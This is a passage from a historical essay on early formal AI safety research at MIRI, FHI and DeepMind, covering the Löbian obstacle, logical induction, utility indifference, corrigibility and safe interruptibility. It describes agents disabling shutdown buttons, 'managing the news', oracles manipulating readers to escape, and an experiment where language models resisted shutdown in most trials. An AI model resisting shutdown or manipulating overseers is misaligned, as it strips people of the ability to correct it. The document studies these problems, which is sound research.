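The agent's goal is still the right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been the third of the four old locations, the same table would give location 4 a utility of 1 and location 3 about 0.5, a result that is harder to judge. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped others would take up the problem.

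### A new name and a new purpose

In 2013 SIAI became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and made technical research its main activity, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that investigated MIRI in 2016. For several years before that, it had mostly written for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted the Singularity Summit conference. Burden and colleagues date the new name to 2012, but 2013 is better supported because MIRI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account before publication. The institute's own writing also applied the new name to earlier events, as when Yudkowsky referred in June 2013 to a "November 2012 MIRI Workshop".

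The new research developed partly at that workshop, where MIRI invited outside mathematicians and programmers to work on a problem together for several days. Some of them later joined the staff. Mihály Bárász, who attended in November 2012, became a full-time researcher about four years later. MIRI kept holding workshops and counted seven between August 2015 and autumn 2016. By then it employed seven technical researchers and had seven more people on contract. It also ran a summer fellowship and sponsored the local MIRIx workshops.

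### The Löbian obstacle

Participants in the November workshop worked on the question that the staff had described to Karnofsky. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wanted to model an agent that approves building agents very like itself, with the same goals, which in turn approve further copies. They called such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Bárász and Paul Christiano helped refine the work in November, and participants in a second workshop refined it further in April 2013. Yudkowsky then posted a draft of about 20,000 words on LessWrong, a web forum, with an announcement titled *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013).

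Everitt and colleagues' theorem on realistic agents, proved three years later, assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. An agent that builds a cleverer successor can't know this, because if it could work out everything the successor would do, the successor would not be cleverer. It therefore needs a more general reason to trust the successor, and the natural one is that the successor reasons soundly.

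Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this with agents that act only on proofs. Suppose an agent runs a power station and its goal is that the reactor never overheats. It takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action leads to this goal. It is considering a faster replacement that follows the same rule, also using T. A person would approve the replacement by reasoning that it acts only on what T proves, and whatever T proves is true, so everything it does will keep the reactor from overheating. The agent cannot complete this argument because it cannot prove that whatever T proves is true.

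The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a consistent system strong enough to reason about its own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Write □P for "T proves P" and ⊢ for "proves". Löb's theorem is then:

$$\text{If } T\vdash(\Box P\rightarrow P),\ \text{ then } T\vdash P.$$

In words, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P. For example, let P be "1 + 1 = 3". If T could prove "if T proves that 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3", it would also prove that 1 + 1 = 3. So a consistent T cannot prove even this about itself.

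The proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then P is true". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence in arithmetic. Assume that T proves □P → P, and suppose that T also proved L. A proof of L can be checked inside T, so T would prove both "L is provable" and "if L is provable, then P", and therefore P. By the assumption, P would then be true. So if T proves L, then P is true, which is what L states. This argument can be carried out in T, so T does prove L, and therefore P.

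To approve its replacement, the agent needs the following to be provable for every action b that the replacement might take:

$$\Box(b\rightarrow G)\rightarrow(b\rightarrow G)$$

By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions where it already proves that b leads to G. The agent would therefore have to check in advance every action its successor might take, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

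One way around the problem is for the first agent to use a stronger system than its successor. If the first agent uses T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses plain T. But that successor can approve only agents that use a still weaker system. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each added on top of the last, can approve ten generations of successors, each able to prove less than the one before, after which the process stops. This is a poor solution because a self-improving machine should gain reasoning power with each rewrite. The researchers found technical ways to avoid the loss in some settings, but MIRI's own staff described the results as partial.

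MIRI's researchers accepted that no practical machine will act only on proofs. But they argued that engineers use formal logic where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that a machine might do the same before rewriting itself. They also reported that many of the same difficulties carried over to early systems that combined logic with probability. Stuart Armstrong of FHI had pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he did not show that such agents would approve their successors. The theorem therefore identifies a limit on agents that act only on proofs, and its practical importance depends on how closely a real machine's most careful reasoning resembles formal proof.

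Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Bárász and colleagues studied players that are computer programs and can read each other's source code. If each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, both cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. This reasoning is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem P is provable. A program that cooperates only when it finds such a proof never cooperates with one that betrays it, provided its proof system is sound. Later work extended Löb's theorem to programs with limited memory and processing speed.

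### The agent foundations agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's whole programme in a technical report, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct mistakes. Most of the report concerns reliability, because they thought it had the most questions researchers could already work on.

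Soares and Fallenstein compared the field to chess before computers. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches through the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the full tree, but it would be hard to explain why any practical chess program works without the idea of searching it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equally exact statement of what a reliable general agent is supposed to do. They conceded that practice often comes before theory, but argued that this order is too dangerous when mistakes can kill people.

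Their agenda divides the theory of reliable agents into four topics:

- **Realistic world-models.** The agenda asks what it would mean for an agent to learn well when, unlike AIXI, it is part of the world it has to model. It also takes up de Blanc's problem, with the example of an agent that has to find diamond in a model of the world that may not mention atoms.
- **Decision theory.** To choose an action, an agent has to consider what would happen if it did something else. This is hard to define when the agent is a fixed program that will in fact take only one action. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the usual method holds the copy's choice constant while varying its own, and recommends betrayal, even though the two must choose alike.
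- **Logical uncertainty.** An agent may know exactly how a machine works and still not have had time to work out what it will do.
- **Vingean reflection.** This is reasoning about agents cleverer than oneself, and includes the Löbian obstacle. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is to predict such agents.

The other two topics were error tolerance, which includes corrigibility, and value learning. The researchers had only small models of corrigibility, such as an agent with a shutdown button, which MIRI studied jointly with FHI.

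Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that seemed tractable and neglected. They left out program verification, although they considered it crucial, because an active community was already working on it. They also preferred problems that people couldn't safely leave to an advanced AI. For example, a machine with an incentive to deceive its programmers couldn't safely help to remove that incentive, whereas one with poor vision could still help to improve computer vision.

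### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result from these years concerned logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, September 2016) described an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time.

This needs a new theory because the laws of probability require a consequence to be at least as probable as whatever implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. A real reasoner has to calculate the digit, and needs sensible probabilities until it has finished. Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive set of probabilities for logical statements in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that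 no computer can even approximate it.

Garrabrant and colleagues pictured the reasoner as a stock market. Each statement is a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on a given day means the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 75% that day. Traders look at the prices and buy or sell shares, while a slow process proves theorems alongside the market.

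Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits a market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Possible gains and losses on any day include every outcome not yet ruled out by the theorems proved so far. For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the statement is proved on day 10. Until then, no proof rules out the statement being false, so the trader could lose up to $4.50. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1, so the trader is $5 ahead that day and gains another 50 cents every day after.

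The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The criterion relaxes the standard in an old argument for ordinary probability theory, which holds that a rational person's beliefs should never allow a bookmaker to guarantee a profit from them. Nobody with limited computing power can meet that standard for beliefs about mathematics, so Garrabrant and colleagues required protection only against bookmakers whose computing power is also limited.

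They proved that a computer can meet this criterion. For any one trader, there are prices at which it does not trade. The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into a single large one, adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which that combined trader does not trade. This works only if trades change smoothly as prices change. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it is true, so traders should buy, and at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. If traders switched abruptly at 50 cents, no price would settle the market. If they switch gradually, there is a price in between at which they do neither.

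Many other properties follow from the criterion in the same way, because some efficient trader could exploit the market if it lacked any one of them. For example, every price must eventually settle down. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying low and selling high. In the limit, every theorem has a probability of 1, every disproved statement has a probability of 0, and all the probabilities together obey the ordinary laws of probability.

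The more useful results concern what happens before then. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs, and no general proof covers all of them. For each input, the statement "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down but slow to prove. Call the nth such statement φₙ, and let ℙₙ be the prices on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that

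$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)=1.$$

So the market comes to give the nth statement a high probability by day n, even if a proof will take until day n squared or far longer. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these statements at, say, 90 cents or less, wait for each proof and collect the difference. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could reasonably trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new claims before checking them once he had verified enough of the earlier ones. Where no efficient pattern exists, the market's probabilities settle at the frequency with which such statements are true. For example, it gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, if those digits are hard to predict.

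Logical inductors also come to assign high probability to the consistency of the theory they reason about, and to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. This is relevant to the Löbian obstacle because it shows that a reasoner can learn to expect its proof system to be reliable without being able to prove it. But a logical inductor forms beliefs without choosing actions, so it is not yet an agent that could approve a successor.

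Logical inductors also match Solomonoff's predictor, on which AIXI is based, in predicting sequences of observations. In the limit, they give any sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it. Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, they can give a positive probability to the set of all consistent completions of Peano arithmetic.

The guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, which is a serious weakness. Someone could replace all of a logical inductor's beliefs on day 23 with nonsense and it would still satisfy the criterion. The algorithm also uses computing resources inefficiently. It has 12 of the 17 properties that Garrabrant and colleagues listed as desirable. Of the other five, one is provably incompatible with two that it has, and two would require it to choose what to reason about. They called the result "theoretically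 interesting but ultimately impractical". It still went much further than the earlier proposals in answering the agenda's question about what good reasoning under logical uncertainty could mean.

### How MIRI's results circulated

The logical induction paper first appeared on arXiv and was discussed on two mathematics blogs. A few weeks later, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether MIRI would publish it properly. MIRI replied that it was submitting the paper to journals, but that the advantage of working outside a university was not being under pressure to publish. It cited the draft "Optimal Predictors" as useful research that would do little to win over academics.

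MIRI's results reflect this attitude. When Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work of the previous 18 months, MIRI submitted five items, all on the agent foundations agenda. One was in the proceedings of a conference on computer-assisted proof, two were arXiv preprints and one was an unpublished draft. The fifth was logical induction, which MIRI presented in person and had not yet written up. The tiling agents draft had started on a forum, and the agenda itself was a numbered technical report.

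A forum draft can attract comments within hours, and the draft on tiling agents drew 259. But researchers who read only journals and conference papers would have missed most of MIRI's work, and anonymous referees had examined little of it. MIRI sometimes used established venues. In 2016 its fellows and associates co-wrote two papers for UAI, the conference where Leike won the student prize, and said they planned to publish more there.

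### The machine learning agenda and what came after

In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on how to make safe systems that descend from then-current machine learning. Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch set it out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The research problems included getting a system to detect when its training examples fit more than one interpretation, and discouraging it from causing large side effects. At the time of its review, Open Philanthropy found that very little work had been done on this agenda.

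MIRI kept its older agenda going alongside the new one. It argued that people could align only a small share of possible advanced AI designs with their interests, and it doubted that existing machine learning techniques would lead to such designs. It thought better theory might steer later developers towards designs they could understand. In 2015 it had set itself the "very ambitious" goal of having, by 2020, a fully naturalised AIXI, an ideal agent that is part of its own environment. It regarded logical induction as a promising step towards that goal.

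The goal was still distant four years later, when Demski and Garrabrant (2019) published *Embedded Agency*, which they called an informal survey of the obstacles. An embedded agent must use a model of the world that fits inside the world, and must reason about itself as one more physical object. These were largely the problems of the 2014 agenda, organized around the gap between the agent and its environment.

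In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It had returned to advocacy, this time against building superintelligent AI, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for a halt to its development. Demski left MIRI in August 2024 but continued the work on tiling. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaced agents that act on proofs with agents that maximise expected utility, and sketched basic results on when such agents keep their properties over time.

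## The Future of Humanity Institute's technical work

### How a philosophy institute came to hire AI safety researchers

Unlike MIRI, FHI was part of a university department, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and in its early years it had to satisfy academic funders and colleagues. Anders Sandberg, one of its researchers, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, its director. They felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as scholarship. New recruits also had to make sense to the outside faculty members on the appointment panels.

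FHI's first large project, from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving people's mental abilities. By 2010 this work was winding down because its likely effects seemed minor compared with those of AI and global catastrophes. Bostrom had begun a book on threats to human survival in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. An AGI study group at FHI discussed the work in progress, and this led to separate research papers.

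FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. Dewey had already proposed the value learner at AGI-11. FHI had also published Armstrong's main idea before hiring him, in a five-page technical report in 2010. Sandberg says FHI held very few planning meetings and people worked out ideas together on whiteboards. Contracts lasted two or three years, and FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30% of the people it hired.

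### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it was turning against people. A capable AI would foresee this and first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do this, and people could still stop it.

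Armstrong wanted a method that would work even if nobody understood the AI's goals. If people could specify exactly which outcomes counted as turning against them, they could simply give those outcomes a very low utility. He proposed connecting the explosives to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, with two possible results. If X = 1 the explosives go off, and if X = 0 they fail. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to that event. Let E₁ be the worlds in which X = 1 and E₀ those in which X = 0, and let U be the average utility of a set of worlds. The agent keeps its old utility function u when X = 0. When X = 1, it uses a corrected one:

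$$v(\omega)=u(\omega)-U(E_1)+U(E_0)$$

Here ω is any world in E₁. The correction subtracts the utility the agent expected if the explosives went off and adds the utility it expected if they failed. Averaged over E₁, the first two terms cancel and leave U(E₀), so the agent expects the same utility either way. Armstrong proved that its decisions before the event do not depend on the probability that X = 1. The designers can therefore make this probability almost 1.

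The same method applies to an ordinary off button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, described a button that sends a shutdown signal along a wire, where a random event almost always lets the signal through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warehouse robot gets a utility of 10 for a full day's work and 2 if its operators shut it down partway. There is a 50% chance that they will press the button. The robot can disable the button or press it itself, and either action reduces its utility by 1 through lost work. Its expected utility is 6 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it, so it disables the button.

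Armstrong's correction adds 10 − 2 = 8 to the utility of being shut down. The table compares this with other possible bonuses.

| Bonus for being shut down | Value of leaving the button alone | Value of disabling it | Value of pressing it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 1 | Disables it |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 5 | Disables it |
| 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leaves it alone |
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 13 | Presses it |

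In this example, any bonus between 6 and 10 stops the robot interfering. As interference gets easier, this range shrinks towards 8. The right bonus also depends on the robot's prospects. If a large order raises the value of a full day to 30, a bonus of 8 is far too small. Armstrong's formula therefore calculates a separate correction for each history.

Armstrong's method leaves the agent's beliefs accurate but makes it behave as if it thought shutdown was impossible. It would be simpler to make the agent believe that nobody will ever press the button, but the forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* gives a reason to avoid this. The agent might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs and change them back, because it would still prefer to survive.

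Indifference has a drawback, because an indifferent agent has no reason to protect the button either. Armstrong noted that it might dismantle the button for raw materials, so designers would have to combine indifference with other safeguards. He expected agents that rewrite themselves to keep the correction in most cases, but not if, for example, another agent threatened to destroy any AI that had it.

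### The corrigibility paper

Armstrong then worked with Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI on what a complete solution to the shutdown problem would require. They released their paper, *Corrigibility*, in October 2014, and MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2014), introduced corrigibility as a new problem area. They then published the paper at a workshop of the AAAI conference in Austin, Texas (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015).

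Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that had no incentive to resist shutdown. They rejected the obvious approach of penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button, because the agent would still gain from misleading its programmers and would search for ways of doing so that the penalty did not cover. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

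Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, then observes whether anyone has pressed the button, then takes a final action. The programmers supply a normal utility function U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down safely. Soares and colleagues combined the two with a version of Armstrong's correction:

$$
U=\begin{cases}
U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\
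U_S+f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses it}
\end{cases}
$$

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};\,a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};\,a_1]$$

The correction f makes the expected utility after a press equal to the expected utility without one. Soares and colleagues checked this agent against five requirements:

| Requirement | Does the agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Shut down when somebody presses the button | Yes |
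| 2. Do not prevent people from pressing it | Not always |
| 3. Do not press it or cause others to press it | Not always |
| 4. Build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands | No |
| 5. Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Yes, but as if nobody will press the button |

It meets requirement 1 because f depends only on the first action. After a press, f adds the same amount to every final action, so the agent still chooses the one U_S ranks highest. The agent will also never accept a loss on its normal goal just to change the probability of a press. This seems to satisfy requirements 2 and 3 as well, but Soares and colleagues found a loophole.

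Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent evaluates its actions as if nothing will press the button, and with the arm in place, no press means the coin landed heads. It therefore expects 10 and builds the arm, which breaks requirement 3. If someone else had built an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it, which breaks requirement 2.

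Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news". It could be dangerous outside the example, because an agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointing result so that people would shut it down. The researchers suggested that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical situations might fix the problem.

They thought the failure on requirement 4 would be harder to fix. For example, an agent might be writing software for construction machinery, where adding a stop command would lower the project's normal value from 10 to 9.9. If U_S is 0 when the machinery stops safely after a press and −1,000 when it keeps running, then without the stop command f rises to 1,010 to make up for the expected loss, and the total after a press is 10 again. Because the correction cancels the penalty for a failed shutdown, however large, the agent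 compares only 10 with 9.9 and leaves the command out.

Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes the agent take bad gambles. Armstrong acknowledged in 2015 that an indifferent agent might build subagents that lack the mechanism for updating their values, and hoped a small change would prevent this. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) reports a similar weakness in a simple version of indifference, which gave the agent a reward for shutting down equal to what it would otherwise have expected from then on. This did not always remove the agent's incentive to avoid the shutdown button or to become an agent without one.

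The requirements are also hard to state precisely. An agent that preserved its shutdown behaviour above all else might use all its resources to check that the button worked. It is unclear what shutting down should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a solution.

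Later work has made progress on the original list. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising the discounted total of a single reward cannot meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain class. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) avoids this limit with an agent that ignores future rewards. The agent can refuse any correction without penalty, and its reward for an action is what that action would be worth if it did refuse. A small bonus then makes it accept. In the coin example, this agent would gain nothing from the arm, because refusing to shut down does not change how the coin lands. Hudson's method meets requirements 1, 2, 3 and 5, and an extension addresses requirement 4. However, it gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking corrections when blocking them carries no penalty.

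### Oracles and changing goals

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also published a paper on how to control oracles, AIs that only answer questions. An oracle might word its answers to manipulate people, perhaps into letting it out. Armstrong proposed passing each answer through a random process with a tiny chance of erasing it. The designers would then set the oracle's utility when people read the answer equal to its utility when the process erased it. The oracle would choose its answers as if nobody would read them, so it would have no reason to manipulate its readers. The designers would still need a way to reward accuracy that did not depend on anyone reading the answer.

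In his 2015 paper, Armstrong showed that an agent that learns its values, like the one Dewey had proposed, may prefer not to learn. His deliberately absurd example is an agent that gives equal probability to two goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask its programmer which goal is right. By its present mixed values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up doing either, so it expects an average of 1. Killing three people without asking scores 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask.

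One remedy is to judge each possible future by the values the agent would have in it. Asking would then be worth 1 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 2, and the agent would ask. But if it could predict that the programmer would say "cake", asking would be worth only 1, and it would avoid the question again. To rule this out, Armstrong required that, whatever else the agent learns, none of its actions change the probability it expects to give each goal. He did not know how to build such an agent, so he returned to indifference.

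When people switch the agent from a utility function u to a new one v, a correction compensates the agent by subtracting the value it expected from v and adding the value it would have expected from keeping u. The agent pursues only u until the switch and only v afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch. But before the switch, it will also sacrifice any amount of future value under v for a tiny gain under u. For example, a robot that makes paper today and will protect trees tomorrow would cut down a whole forest today for one extra sheet. Armstrong accepted that this behavior follows from the design and may be undesirable.

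Armstrong and O'Rourke later set out a range of such techniques in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). In their example, a robot is supposed to give wristbands only to adults at the door of a concert, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Because it is rewarded for serving drinks, it gives everybody a wristband. In one solution, the reward for a drink depends on whether the customer would have received a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot cannot change this, so it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands.

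### Arguments without theorems

Sandberg writes that FHI "formalized" two ideas from the early AI safety community, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom named both ideas and stated them carefully, but he argued for them in prose without proving theorems. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. It is meant to counter the assumption that a more intelligent machine would naturally adopt better goals. Burden and colleagues describe the thesis as a conjecture.

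The instrumental convergence thesis builds on Omohundro's argument that machines with very different goals will share drives such as self-preservation. Even a limited goal may not prevent these drives. Burden and colleagues retell Bostrom's example of a machine that has to make one million paperclips and then shut down. The machine can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep acquiring resources to recount them.

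In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have several goals, and that self-preservation could help with one and conflict with another. An agent that cared about people's wishes could also treat a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Soares and colleagues had considered an agent that is uncertain about its goal and learns it from people, but were not convinced by this approach. If its programmers had told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it might learn which drugs produce the most of it, and then resist attempts to stop it drugging everyone. So Thorstad's argument works only if the agent already has a roughly correct idea of what people want.

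Tests on language models provide limited evidence. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. Asking the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When DeepMind researchers told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad points out that the original experiment covered a single task in which carrying on did no serious harm.

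Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman also modelled a race between teams building advanced AI, in which a team could move faster by taking less care. *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports*, a post on LessWrong, highlights the surprising result that teams take the most risks when they know their own or their opponents' capabilities. Eric Drexler, who joined FHI in 2011, questioned the agent model itself, arguing in 2019 that in many situations people could get the benefits of advanced AI without building a system that had its own goals.

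### Closure

FHI grew to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring, and many researchers left. The faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" for FHI's closure. In one case, staff had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg also admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how colleagues would receive its messages, and did not adapt its informal structure well as it grew. Sandberg, an insider, describes his account as neither unbiased nor complete, and the faculty might explain the closure differently.

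## DeepMind before and after its sale to Google

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published a paper on how to interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to resist interruption. It appears to be DeepMind's first formal AI safety paper, published when the company was more than five years old. DeepMind's founders had worried about the dangers of AI from the start, but until then their concern had influenced the terms of the company's sale to Google more than its published research.

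### Legg, Hassabis and the search for money

Shane Legg finished his doctorate under Hutter in 2008 and went on to University College London. There he met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer who was taking a doctorate in neuroscience. The usual story is that the two bonded in 2009 at a lecture on the dangers of AI. In 2011, Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of engineered diseases.

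Hassabis planned to pursue general intelligence differently from Hutter. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), he explained his approach in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference SIAI co-hosted. He wanted to learn the brain's general methods, such as replaying experiences during sleep, and turn them into software. He rejected both writing out the rules of thought by hand and copying the brain's physical wiring. Hutter had started from a definition of the ideal agent, so DeepMind's early research probably owed less to AIXI than Legg's training suggests.

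Hodson calls the talk an alibi, because Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation so that he could have a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. The blogger millicosm, retelling Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) in *Book Review*, writes that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky introduced both founders to Thiel, who invested.

The two accounts are compatible, and Mallaby is probably the better source on this point. His publisher advertises "unprecedented access", whereas Hassabis refused to speak to Hodson, who relied on 25 people, most of them anonymous. But anyone Mallaby asked was recalling a conversation from well over a decade earlier. If his version is right, SIAI's founder helped DeepMind get its first funding, though that money may not have come from concern about safety. Thiel had told the 2009 summit that his biggest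 fear was that the singularity, a runaway improvement in machine intelligence, would take too long to arrive.

### The conditions of the sale

By 2013 Hassabis was spending half his time raising money, and he decided to sell DeepMind. Facebook offered more than Google. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history, Hassabis turned down Facebook's offer because Mark Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google also credibly promised enough computing power.

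Google completed the purchase in January 2014. In the year before, the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement, according to a person familiar with the transaction who spoke to Hodson. Senior London barristers drafted it to stop Google from taking sole control of DeepMind's intellectual property. If DeepMind ever built AGI, an Ethics Board would control the core technology. Hodson's source thought this gave DeepMind solid legal backing. The companies never published the board members' names, though another source said all three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were on it. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

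According to Hodson, the agreement settled who would control a finished AGI. Nothing in his account suggests that it required DeepMind to do safety research.

A safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind, and millicosm writes that Hassabis invited him onto the board to avoid hard feelings. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also attended. Hassabis hoped that the best researchers would develop powerful AI as a single team, a little like the Manhattan Project, with no rivals to race against. Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans and by the end of the year were backing a competitor, OpenAI. Hassabis saw this as a betrayal, and in a passage that *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that they used what they had heard "to double-cross him". Musk, however, had his own objections to Google, including to co-founder Larry Page's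 view that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity.

millicosm judged the oversight plan "a complete failure", and no such committee exists today. In 2019 Hodson cited another protection, that many employees felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. That protection has also weakened. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026) and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026).

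### What DeepMind published before 2016

DeepMind's best-known papers from these years aimed to make reinforcement learning more capable. In December 2013 the company demonstrated a program that had learned to play the Atari game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy a wall of blocks. The program learned on its own to send the ball behind the wall, where it destroys many blocks on the rebound. Hodson points out that the program would have failed if the bat had been even slightly higher on the screen. It also needed a score that measured success exactly, which few real tasks provide.

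DeepMind seems to have published no formal safety work before 2016. Its researchers took an agent's score as given in their papers, while formal safety researchers of the time studied what an agent would do to the source of its score.

### How an interruption can teach the wrong lesson

Orseau and Armstrong presented their paper at the UAI conference in New York in June 2016. Armstrong was a fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute and a research associate of MIRI, so both announced the paper as partly their own.

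*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or go out and carry one in for a reward of 1, since carrying boxes is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing for that trip. If each trip counts as one job, going out is worth an average of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside. The designers set the rewards correctly, but their interventions changed the task. Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's experience is also likely to introduce a bias.

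Armstrong's earlier method dealt with a single interruption by paying the agent compensation. The new paper deals with repeated interruptions and leaves the rewards alone. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, as if it had decided to act differently for a while. Let π be the agent's normal policy and π^INT the policy it follows when interrupted, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. After a history h, the probability that it takes action a is:

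$$\theta_t\,I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t\,I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

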